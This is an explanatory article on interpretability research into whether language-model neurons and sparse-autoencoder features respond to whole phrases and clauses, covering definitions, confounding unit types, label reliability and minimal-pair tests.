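# Neurons that respond to whole phrases and clauses in language models

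## Background: tokens, neurons, features and phrases

Some components of a language model stay active throughout a phrase or clause, such as a clause about music, and stop when it ends. They interest researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse engineer what neural networks compute, because a model reads text one small piece at a time and has no labels showing which pieces belong together. Many of the components that researchers have explained respond to something much smaller than a clause. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes one that fires on the "ing" of "Trending" and three that fire on the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. It mentions "any clause that describes music" only in passing, as an example of the more abstract things that components in the middle of a network respond to.

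### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Here is a sentence with its tokens numbered:

The(1) cellist(2) ,(3) who(4) had(5) studied(6) in(7) Prague(8) for(9) ten(10) years(11) ,(12) played(13) a(14) slow(15) sonata(16) .(17)

The numbering treats every word as one token. A real model might well split "cellist" or "sonata" into several tokens, which would change the numbering but not the grammar.

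Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "played a slow", a decent model gives "sonata" a higher probability than "bicycle". The dominant architecture for language models is the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced.

A transformer keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. The vector starts as a plain encoding of the token, and each layer of the network then adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. To give an idea of scale, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each of its vectors holds 4,096 numbers. A layer makes two additions, one from attention and one from a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron):

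new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the vector at any layer therefore equals the starting encoding plus everything the layers have added so far, so we can ask what each component contributed.

Attention is the part that moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a weight for every position, including the current one, and adds in a weighted mix of what those positions hold. The weights on later positions are always zero, because the model sets their scores to minus infinity before turning scores into weights. So "Prague"(8) can draw only on tokens 1 to 8.

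This is causal attention. Later tokens do not change the vectors at earlier positions, so the vector at "years"(11) may carry information about the cellist and about "who", but the comma and "played" cannot affect it. Tokens 1 to 11 do not settle whether the clause ends at "years", because the sentence could continue "for ten years with her aunt".

### Neurons

The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function there, and projects the result back down to the size of the residual stream. A neuron is one coordinate of that hidden layer. Its activation is

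a = f(w·x + b)

where x is the residual-stream vector at the position (after some rescaling), w is the neuron's list of input weights, b is a fixed offset and f is the nonlinear function. The product w·x multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, so for vectors of a given length it is largest when x points the same way as w. A simple choice of f is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Suppose b is −2. If w·x comes to 5 at "studied"(6), the activation is 3. If w·x comes to 1 at "a"(14), the sum is −1 and the activation is 0. The neuron then adds its own output vector, multiplied by a, to the residual stream.

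Training fixes w and b, which are the same at every position. The neuron computes a from the current x alone, without using its activation at the previous token. If it is active from token 4 to token 11, eight separate calculations have each produced a high value. Whatever keeps the neuron active must be present in all eight vectors, either because attention has copied it into them or because the eight words have something in common to begin with.

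Many current models use a gated variant. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) write its activation as a = σ(g)·u, where g and u are different weighted sums of x and σ is the nonlinear function. A gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Shabalin and Piotrowski count the two signs as separate features because each corresponds to a different direction in the input.

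*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses "neuron" more broadly, for any single coordinate of any component, including each of the 768 numbers that come out of a layer of BERT, an older language model. A good reason to prefer the narrow use is that f acts separately on each coordinate in the hidden layer of a standard MLP, which gives those coordinates a special status. One could rotate the axes of the residual stream, and adjust the surrounding weights to match, without changing what the model does, so a single coordinate there need not mean anything.

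Even in the hidden layer, neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and language models seem to have a lot of them. Raters who spent a minute or two on each neuron of an ordinary transformer, looking at the passages that activated it most strongly, found a plausible explanation for only about 35% of the neurons.

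The usual account of this is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. In a plane, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, but a space of thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles. Each concept can therefore have its own direction with only a little interference, as long as few concepts are present at once. A neuron's axis then partly aligns with many of these directions, so the neuron fires for all of those concepts. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis, and they cite a result of Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

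### Features and sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions that do not line up with neurons, one can go looking for the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train for this purpose on vectors collected from the model. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, an encoder first computes an activation for each feature i:

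zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

This has the same form as the formula for a neuron, with eᵢ as the input weights. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from the features that are active:

x̂ = c + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction that feature i contributes and c is a constant vector. There are usually many more features than there are numbers in x, so without some restriction the network could rebuild x in endless uninformative ways. The restriction comes from the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

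‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the error of the rebuilt vector. The right-hand term penalizes activation and pushes most of the zᵢ to exactly zero, with λ setting the size of the penalty. The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of dᵢ, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to compensate, without becoming any sparser. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and limit the number of active features instead.

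Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. But roughly 65% of the features in the largest SAE did not fire once in a sample of ten million tokens.

A standard SAE also encodes each token independently, as an MLP does. Researchers have since trained SAEs to carry information from one token to the next, for example in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026).

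Researchers moved from neurons to features mainly because features were easier to explain. Templeton and colleagues first checked that the two were different. For a random subset of features, they searched all the earlier layers for the neuron with the most similar activations. For 82% of these features, even the best match had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They then had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, write explanations of 100 random features and 100 random neurons and use them to predict activations on new text. On this test, the features were significantly more interpretable than the neurons.

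That settled the question for a while, but two papers from 2026 have reopened it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons measured the MLP in the wrong place, at its output instead of in its hidden layer. They tested whether a model picks a verb that agrees with its subject, and looked for the smallest set of components that could reproduce this behaviour while all the others were fixed at their average values. Measuring in the hidden layer made that set about 100 times smaller. With a better method of scoring each neuron's contribution, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B nearly reproduced the full behaviour.

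Shabalin and Piotrowski studied transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but are trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. In the late layers of many models, features that closely matched a single neuron made up around half or more of the transcoder's activations.

The same paper also has results that favour learned features, including one about phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and checked whether the unit that best predicted each phrase fired on it in the passage where the unit was most active. The best transcoder feature did so for 75.6% of the phrases, and the best neuron for almost none. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder over the full range. So a neuron that looks like a clean detector of music clauses on its twenty best examples may respond to something else at weaker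 activations. Elhage and colleagues later gave much the same warning about their own ratings. It seems wise to consider both neurons and features, and to be more suspicious of evidence that consists only of top examples.

### Phrases and clauses

A phrase is a group of words that acts as one part of a sentence. "A slow sonata"(14–16) is a phrase because it is the object of "played" and could be replaced by "it". "Prague for ten"(8–10) is also a run of consecutive tokens, but it is not a phrase because it has no grammatical role of its own and no single word could replace it.

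A clause is a phrase with a verb at its centre. The main clause of the cellist sentence has the verb "played", and it contains a second clause with the verb "studied". The inner clause, "who had studied in Prague for ten years" (4–11), is a relative clause, which is a clause that describes a noun. English relative clauses often begin with "who", "which" or "that". Here "who" refers to the cellist and is the subject of "had studied".

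| Tokens | Words | Kind of phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | The cellist, who had studied in Prague for ten years, played a slow sonata | main clause |
| 1–11 | The cellist, who had studied in Prague for ten years | noun phrase, the subject of "played" |
| 4–11 | who had studied in Prague for ten years | relative clause |
| 5–11 | had studied in Prague for ten years | verb phrase |
| 7–8 | in Prague | prepositional phrase |
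| 9–11 | for ten years | prepositional phrase |
| 10–11 | ten years | noun phrase |
| 13–16 | played a slow sonata | verb phrase |
| 14–16 | a slow sonata | noun phrase |

Phrases can contain other phrases. "Ten years" is inside "for ten years", which is inside the verb phrase, which is inside the relative clause, which is inside the subject of the whole sentence. All five end at token 11. If a unit switches off right after "years", we can't tell from that alone which of the five it was responding to, if any. The start of the clause is more informative, since only the relative clause in this table begins at "who".

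The commas at 3 and 12 lie outside the relative clause and set it off as extra information about a cellist the reader can already identify. Without them, "the cellist who had studied in Prague" would single out one cellist among several.

A relative clause can also put many tokens between a subject and its verb, such as the ten between "cellist" and "played". Arora and colleagues tested agreement across relative clauses with fragments like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next word should be "does" to agree with "athlete", even though the plural "managers" is closer.

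A unit, whether neuron or feature, has one activation per token, so it has eight activations over the relative clause. No single one of them is a response to the clause. Sajjad and colleagues describe the common practice for phrases, which is to aggregate a neuron's activations over the words, but a simple average can hide large differences between tokens. A unit with an activation of 8 on "studied" and 0 on the other seven tokens averages 1, and so does a unit that stays at 1 from "who" to "years". The first looks like a word detector. The second might be tracking the clause, or it might have been at 1 since the start of the paragraph because the paragraph is about musicians. We therefore still need to define what it means for a unit to respond to tokens 4 to 11 as a whole.

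## What counts as responding to a phrase or clause

### The SoLU study

Elhage and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, came across their example of clauses about music while trying to make MLP neurons easier to understand. They had made little progress with ordinary models, so they changed the activation function. Their replacement is the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(v) = v × softmax(v)

Here v lists the inputs w·x + b of all the neurons in a layer at one position. The softmax function turns these inputs into fractions that add up to 1, with the largest inputs getting most of the total, and SoLU multiplies each input by its fraction. Inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), because the large values suppress the small ones. Inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) stay almost the same, while each input in (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter. A concept on one neuron therefore keeps nearly all its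 strength, while one spread over many neurons is weakened. SoLU's designers hoped training would then put more concepts on single neurons.

Models with SoLU alone performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, made up for the loss, and the team used this combination in most of its experiments.

The team took 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes, from 1 layer to 64 layers (50 billion parameters). Some of the researchers rated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron they usually saw 20 passages with the active tokens highlighted in red, and they marked it as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, they marked about 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable,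 compared with about 35% of ordinary neurons. At 64 layers the gap narrowed to 42% against 33%. The team did not know why, but one of its suggestions is that neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognize in a minute or two. SoLU may not account for all of the improvement, since a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the two.

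The instructions to raters gave two examples of an acceptable rule: the word "apple" and "any phrase relating to music". The music rule would fit both a neuron that fired on every word of "played a slow sonata" and one that fired only on "sonata". The percentages therefore count neurons with a recognizable theme, regardless of how many consecutive words they fire on.

Elhage and colleagues also explored their larger models without a fixed procedure and found a rough pattern. Neurons in early layers combine tokens into words and set phrases, such as "machine learning". Neurons in middle layers respond to more abstract things, such as clauses about music. One of them fires on numbers only when they give a count of people. Neurons in late layers split words back into tokens. For example, one fires on "st" and raises the probability of "rag", which helps the model write "stragglers" piece by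 piece. The team calls these findings very preliminary.

The number neuron is abstract, but it fires only on the number itself. In English the noun normally follows the number, as in "ten years", and with causal attention the model has no access to the noun at that point, so the neuron must rely on clues in the earlier words. Its activity depends on a whole stretch of text but lasts for one token. A neuron for clauses about music could behave the same way, firing once per clause, where the musical subject becomes clear. To say that a unit responds to a clause, we need to know both what its activity depends on and how long the activity lasts.

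### Defining a span response

Take some kind of span, such as relative clauses. A unit has a span response to that kind if it is active on most of the tokens in such spans and on few of the tokens around them. Two fractions make this measurable. With θ as the threshold above which a unit counts as active,

coverage = tokens inside the span with activation above θ ÷ all tokens inside the span

leakage = tokens outside the span with activation above θ ÷ all tokens outside the span

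The relative clause in the cellist sentence has eight tokens (4–11), and the rest of the sentence has nine. A unit active on tokens 4 to 9 and on token 11 has a coverage of 7/8 and a leakage of zero. A unit active on every token in the sentence has a coverage of 1, but its leakage is also 1. A unit active only on "years" has a coverage of 1/8. It seems natural to read "most" as more than half, although the exact figure is not important. A single sentence is weak evidence, so both fractions should be averages over many spans.

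The choice of tokens outside the span matters more than the cut-off. If these tokens come from random documents, a unit that is active throughout every article on classical music will be mistaken for a detector of clauses about music. The outside tokens should include the words just before and just after each span.

Coverage keeps information that a single average or maximum loses. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, averaged activations over whole sequences to find neurons for particular languages. They warn that this average cannot separate a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns, since both score higher on French text. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took the maximum over the tokens of a phrase. This is reasonable for testing whether anything in the phrase activates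 the neuron, but a neuron that fires only on "sonata" in "played a slow sonata" gets the full score, while its coverage is 1/4.

### Units that are easy to confuse with span responses

Researchers have documented several kinds of unit that might seem to respond to a whole span if you see only a few examples. The simplest are token detectors, which Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) looked for in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, using OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT neurons use the ReLU function, so inactive neurons have an activation of exactly zero and there is no need to choose a threshold. A neuron counted as a token detector if, for some set of at most five tokens, it fired at least 95% of the time when one of them appeared and they accounted for at least 95% of its activations. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 such neurons.

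The tokens in a set are usually variants of one word. Voita and colleagues show one neuron that detects "he", "him" and "himself", capitalized or not, and another that detects "school", "schools" and "schooling". More than 80% of the token detectors also write a vector to the residual stream that points away from the tokens they detect. The "school" neuron lowers the score of "school" as the next token and raises the scores of "girl", "boy" and "district".

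The same study covers detectors of n-grams, which are fixed sequences of n tokens. Its procedure attributes a neuron's activation at a position to the n-gram that ends there. A detector of "for ten years" is therefore a neuron that fires on "years" when it follows "for ten", and it need not be active on all three tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues searched seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) for neurons that fire on one compound, such as "social security", but not when either word appears in another pair. For each of 21 compounds, they found many neurons that seemed to do this almost perfectly. On a much wider sample of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. Three neurons in one layer all responded to "social security" and to various other things, but the sum of their activations separated the compound almost perfectly from every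 other word combination in the data. So a small group of neurons may together detect a short phrase even when each of them also responds to other things.

Whole-context neurons have the opposite problem: they stay active too long. Gurnee and colleagues describe neurons that are active on French text, on code in the programming language Go, and on documents from the US patent office. The researchers found these neurons by averaging activation over sequences, then recorded the activation on every token, which ruled out a neuron that responds only to French nouns. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model fires on the word "return", which many programming languages share, only when the code is in Go. A French neuron is active throughout every French relative clause, but it stays active after the clause ends, which shows that it is not specific to relative clauses.

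Positional neurons can also be active over a long run of tokens, but they depend on how far into the text the run is. Voita and colleagues found them by measuring how much a token's position tells us about whether a neuron is active. If f(p) is the fraction of texts in which the neuron is active at position p, f is its average over all positions, and T is the number of positions, the measure is

I = (1/T) Σ [ f(p) log(f(p)/f) + (1 − f(p)) log((1 − f(p))/(1 − f)) ]

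A neuron with the same f(p) at every position scores zero. A neuron that is always on in the first half of the text and always off in the second half has f = 1/2, and every term of the sum is log 2, so it scores about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The researchers used texts of 2,048 tokens and counted neurons that scored above 0.05. The second layer of the smallest model has ten positional neurons whose ranges together cover all the positions. If a music clause filled one of these ranges, the neuron for that range would switch on and off at the clause's edges. Putting another paragraph before the clause would show that the match was a coincidence.

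Boundary markers fire at the edge of a span. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that always activate on the punctuation at the end of a sentence. They multiplied such a neuron's output vector by the matrix that turns the residual stream into next-token scores, and found that the neuron raises the scores of most capitalized tokens, especially words like "Finally" and "However", and lowers those of most lower-case ones. It also raises the scores of a few lower-case tokens, including "amazon" and "wordpress", presumably because a full stop can be part of a web address. A neuron that stays on throughout a sentence and then switches off also carries information about sentence boundaries, but its activation profile is almost completely different.

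The table applies each description to the cellist sentence. The units are made up, apart from the boundary marker.

| Kind of unit | Example | Active tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Token detector | the word "year" or "years" | 11 |
| N-gram detector | "slow" followed by "sonata" | 16 |
| Positional neuron | fifth to twelfth position in the text | 5–12 |
| Whole-context unit | English prose | 1–17 |
| Boundary marker | punctuation at the end of a sentence | 17 |
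| Span response | relative clause | most of 4–11 |

### Content and structure

A span response can depend on what the words are about or on their grammatical role. A content response depends on subject matter, so a unit for clauses that describe music would switch off if the topic changed, even if the grammar stayed the same. A structural response depends on grammar, so a unit for relative clauses would switch off if the clause were rewritten as another type, even if it were still about the same thing. Some units might need both conditions, such as a unit for relative clauses about music, which either change would switch off.

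Gurnee and colleagues searched the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model for neurons that detect passive verbs, such as "was written". They found one that fires on all passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles inside a clause that modifies a noun, such as "written" in "the sonata written in Prague". Another neuron, one layer later, shows nearly the opposite pattern. It responds to most verbs, particularly infinitives, but not to passive verbs or to participles in certain grammatical roles. Both neurons are sensitive to clause structure, but their reported activity is on verbs and nearby words, which is not a response to the whole clause. Neither neuron exactly matches a textbook grammatical category, so an experiment that checks only those categories may miss the pattern or describe it slightly wrongly.

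### Hard cases

A unit that fires only on music words can still fire on most of the words in a clause. In "played a slow sonata" it might fire on "played" and "sonata", a coverage of 2/4, which is just short of a majority. In "violinists tuned their violins" its coverage could reach 3/4, and a researcher with a collection of such examples might conclude that it responds to clauses about music. Researchers can check this by looking at words with no musical meaning of their own, such as "a" and "their". If the unit does not fire on those, its high coverage comes from the vocabulary of the examples and should fall on clauses with fewer music words.

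The definition requires activity on most tokens, not all, partly because some responses can't start at the first word. At "The"(1) the model has processed nothing about music, so a content response can't start there unless earlier sentences have introduced the subject. A structural response to the relative clause in our example could start immediately, because "who" after a noun and a comma strongly suggests a relative clause. In "the cellist the critics admired", where the relative clause has no "who" or "that", the response would have to start later, when there is more evidence of the clause.

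Interrupted clauses are harder to judge. The clause about music is the whole main clause (tokens 1–16), which has a relative clause in the middle, and "played a slow sonata" is only its verb phrase. A music unit could reasonably stay active or turn off during "who had studied in Prague for ten years", because the cellist was probably studying music there, but this isn't stated. Tokens 4 to 11 are therefore a poor place to test for a response to music, and tokens 13 to 16 are better.

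Some whole-context neurons also have gaps in their activity. Gurnee and colleagues note that many of their code neurons switch off inside comments, which are written in ordinary language, and that their French neuron can fire on a French name in an English text. A code neuron that switches off for each comment has something like a span response to the code between comments. Whether we call it a context neuron or say that it responds to spans then depends mostly on how long those stretches of code are, and the definition has no natural cut-off for length.

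Finally, a unit might switch on at "who" and stay on for about eight tokens, whatever they are. It would cover the relative clause in our sentence very well, but testing it on longer and shorter clauses would show that it only detects "who" and stays on for a while afterward.

### How far to trust a label

Researchers and automated tools describe units with short labels. Neuronpedia, a website with pages for individual features and neurons, labels a feature in layer 36 of Gemma 2 9B "descriptive phrases related to music composition and production" and a feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small "references to the word 'music' or related terms". A language model wrote each label. Taken literally, the first label describes a span response and the second describes a token detector, but a second language model described the GPT-2 feature as "mentions of music and related concepts", which could be either.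 We would need the activations to know which kind of unit each feature is.

Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations doesn't always show what it responds to. Elhage and colleagues added a note to their paper after publication saying that they had become more pessimistic about their ratings. They had hoped that a neuron with a single meaning at its strongest activations would usually have a single meaning overall. Further experiments made them doubt this, particularly for models designed to have clean strong activations. SoLU models are an example, because LayerNorm rescales small activations and so preserves weakly represented concepts. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated passages were much more common after the LayerNorm step than before it. He sorted the passages informally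 and without blinding, but he thought the difference was too striking to be an accident.

Even a neuron's strongest examples can change with the amount of text searched. Gurnee and colleagues used 300 million tokens to plot the many word sequences that activate one neuron in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. When they searched 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest examples were the letters "he" in German words beginning "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those 20 would miss almost everything else that activates the neuron.

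A unit can also appear to respond to different things in different kinds of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of a random set of units in BERT. For unit 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date, and those from novels were about people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who saw only one of these collections would have labelled the unit with confidence. Across four collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit.

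Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried directions chosen at random. For both units and random directions, both annotators found a pattern in at least 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. One reason is that each collection occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, and sentences near each other in that space tend to be alike, so the sentences furthest along any direction in a given collection will probably share something. Bolukbasi and colleagues used "neuron" for a coordinate of the vector that BERT's final layer produces for a whole sentence, so each unit had one activation per sentence and no activation profile. Their percentages may not apply to MLP neurons measured at each token. Still, it is risky to base a label on one kind of text. For example, we can't tell from a collection of concert reviews whether a unit responds to clauses about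 music or to any description of a performance.

Tests for rare categories can also overstate how selective a neuron is. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of titles it catches with the share of its activations that are correct, was above 0.95, where 1 is perfect. But less than half of its activations in the raw data were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. The test had compared titles with a sample of other tokens in which headings were too rare to affect the score much. Clauses about music are also rare. Suppose a unit is active on 90% of tokens in such clauses and on 1% of all other tokens. In a test set with equal numbers of each, 99% of its activations are in music clauses. In ordinary text where one token in 200 belongs to a music clause, the share falls to 31%.

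#### Scoring by simulation

We can test a label by how well it predicts a neuron's activations, rather than relying on a reader's impression. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) did this on a large scale at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of a neuron in the older model GPT-2, based on passages in which the neuron was active. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The Decoder reports that the team produced explanations for all 307,200 neurons. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that the method worked less well on larger models.

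Besides using correlation, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* scored explanations by replacing a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measuring how much the model's predictions changed, with the neuron's average activation as a baseline. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* explains that this takes a lot of compute, and that the team mostly used correlation because it seemed a reasonable substitute.

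A wrong label for a span response can still get a high correlation. Suppose a 100-token passage contains "played a slow sonata", and a unit has an activation of 1 on those four tokens and 0 on the other 96. If the unit is labeled "music words" and the simulator predicts activity only on "played" and "sonata", the correlation is 0.70, although the prediction misses half of the span. If the simulator also counts "slow" as a music word, the correlation rises to 0.86. The incorrect label would then look very good, with only the token "a" as evidence against it.

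Huang and colleagues checked how reliable high scores are. They took a random sample of 300 from the about 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had another language model, GPT-3.5, write sentences containing words or phrases that fitted the explanation, and they separately collected text that activated the neuron. On average, 64% of the fitting words and phrases activated the neuron, and 50% of the strings that activated the neuron fitted the explanation. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Within the sample, the original scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the results of these tests, so they did not help to tell better explanations from worse ones.

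A partly wrong label can still score well because each of the original scores used only ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires on "2000" but not "2001" and is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The error will lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%. Similarly, a unit that responded to clauses about playing music but not to clauses about composing it could score well under the label "clauses about music". To detect the error, we have to write clauses about composing and test whether the unit responds to them.

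#### Several meanings in one neuron

All of these methods look for one label per unit, but recent work suggests that a typical neuron needs more than one. In *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), language models break a neuron's explanation into separate conditions, group similar ones, and improve the wording for each group by checking it against real activations. This produced an average of 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in the four layers tested in Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. After the improvements, the correlation scores were between 0.39 and 0.66, so even separate labels left much of the activity unexplained. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the number of groups depends on the clustering method and the sample of text. They also started from passages with high activations, so neurons may well have further meanings at lower activations.

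*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) found that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept also respond to other concepts, but that the activations for different concepts tended to fall into separate ranges with little overlap. If that holds for clauses, a neuron might respond to descriptions of music with activations between 3 and 5 and to something unrelated with activations between 1 and 2. It would then have high leakage at a threshold of 0.5 but look like a clean detector at 2.5. Reporting coverage and leakage at several thresholds would therefore be more informative than picking one.

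### A test with minimal pairs

A minimal pair is a pair of sentences that differ in one respect. Linguists use minimal pairs to find out which differences matter, and they work just as well for testing units. Suppose one unit is active on "played a slow sonata" and might respond either to music words or to clauses about music. Another is active on "who had studied in Prague for ten years", and we suspect it responds to relative clauses. The following variants of the cellist sentence can distinguish these three possibilities.

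| Sentence | Unit for music words | Unit for clauses about music, on tokens 13–16 | Unit for relative clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The cellist, who had studied in Prague for ten years, played a slow sonata. | "cellist", "sonata" | active on most | active on most of 4–11 |
| B. The cellist, who had studied in Prague for ten years, played for an hour. | "cellist" | active on most | active on most of 4–11 |
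| C. The goalkeeper, who had studied in Prague for ten years, played for an hour. | silent | silent | active on most of 4–11 |
| D. The goalkeeper, who had studied in Prague for ten years, tripped over a cello. | "cello" | silent | active on most of 4–11 |
| E. The cellist said she had studied in Prague for ten years. | "cellist" | does not apply | silent |

Sentences B and C have the same words at tokens 13 to 16, but only in B do those words describe someone making music. A unit that responds to individual words gives the same result for both, since "played" could refer to either a concert or a football match. D has a music word in a clause about an accident. A unit that is active on "played for an hour" in B, but inactive on the same phrase in C and on "tripped over a cello" in D, is a good candidate for one that responds to clauses about music.

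Comparing B with E helps identify units that respond to relative clauses. Tokens 5 to 11 are "had studied in Prague for ten years" in both, and the only earlier differences are at tokens 3 and 4, where E has "said she" instead of the comma and "who". In E these words belong to a clause that reports what the cellist said. A unit that responds only to relative clauses should be inactive there, while a unit that responds to any clause inside another clause should stay active. C and D check that the response persists when the subject changes from a musician to a goalkeeper.

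Two of the lookalikes could still pass these tests. A unit that switches on at "cellist" and stays on for the rest of the text would give the right results on tokens 13 to 16 in all of these sentences. We can check for this by adding ", and then her bus broke down" to the end of B and seeing whether the activity stops. A positional neuron might match the relative clause in A to D, but it would also be active at the same positions in E, which would rule it out. Putting a paragraph of unrelated text before the sentence would also rule it out.

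A unit that passes on one set of sentences might be specific to cellists, so the test also needs sentences about violinists, conductors and singers, and many about people who are not musicians. The relative clauses should vary in length. B is the most demanding of the music examples because the words "for", "an" and "hour" have nothing to do with music. A unit can be active on them only if the model has carried information forward from "cellist", more than ten tokens earlier.

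## How activation is distributed over the tokens of a span

A span response requires activity on most tokens of a span and little on the tokens around it, but the activity need not be even. A unit could stay equally active from "who" to "years", or start weakly and grow stronger through the clause. The table shows five made-up activation profiles for the relative clause in the cellist sentence and the comma after it.

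| Profile | who | had | studied | in | Prague | for | ten | years | , |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Rising | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Opening peak | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Final peak | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Scattered | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

All five profiles have a mean activation of 2 over the clause's eight tokens. Coverage separates them better, although it depends on the threshold θ. With θ = 0.5, every profile except the scattered one has a coverage of at least 6/8. With θ = 1.5, only the level profile (8/8) and the rising one (5/8) cover most of the clause.

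A unit for relative clauses could have a level profile, because "who" identifies the clause type almost immediately. A rising profile makes more sense for content that becomes clear gradually. For a unit that responds to clauses about someone's education, "had" provides no evidence, "studied" provides some, and "ten years" adds more. An opening peak suggests that the unit detects "who" and that the signal then fades, while a final peak suggests that information about the clause has collected at its last word. The final peak could also fall on the comma after the clause. The scattered unit responds to "studied", "Prague" and "years" but not to the words between them. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) describes this pattern as common for SAE features that represent concepts.

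### Why a response may start late and end late

Because attention is causal, a unit has the same activations on two texts for as long as their tokens match. Compare these two sentences:

- She told the cellist that she had met in Prague to sit down.
- She told the cellist that she had met in Prague with a composer.

In the first sentence, "that she had met in Prague" is a relative clause that identifies the cellist. In the second, the same words begin a clause that reports what she told him. The sentences are identical until token 11, after the relative clause has ended, so no unit can be active on the relative clause and inactive on the same words in the other sentence. A unit could still respond to how likely a relative clause is, given the words so far, but it would be equally active in both sentences.

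Names have the same problem on a smaller scale. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, point out that a model can't connect "Space" with Seattle until it reaches "Needle", because "Space" could also begin "Space Jam" or "Space Station". They add that this depends on how familiar and predictable the name is. After "The", "E" and "iff", a model may already have recognized the Eiffel Tower, two tokens before the name ends.

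The end of a clause is easier in one respect, because the activation on the first token after the clause can depend on that token. In "The cellist who had studied in Prague for ten years played a slow sonata", the word "played" shows that the relative clause is over, so a unit can switch off there. The comma in our usual version is less conclusive, because the clause could continue with ", mostly in winter," before the main verb. A unit might therefore stay active on the comma and switch off at "played". A unit that responds to content may stay active for longer, since the text can still be about music after the clause ends.

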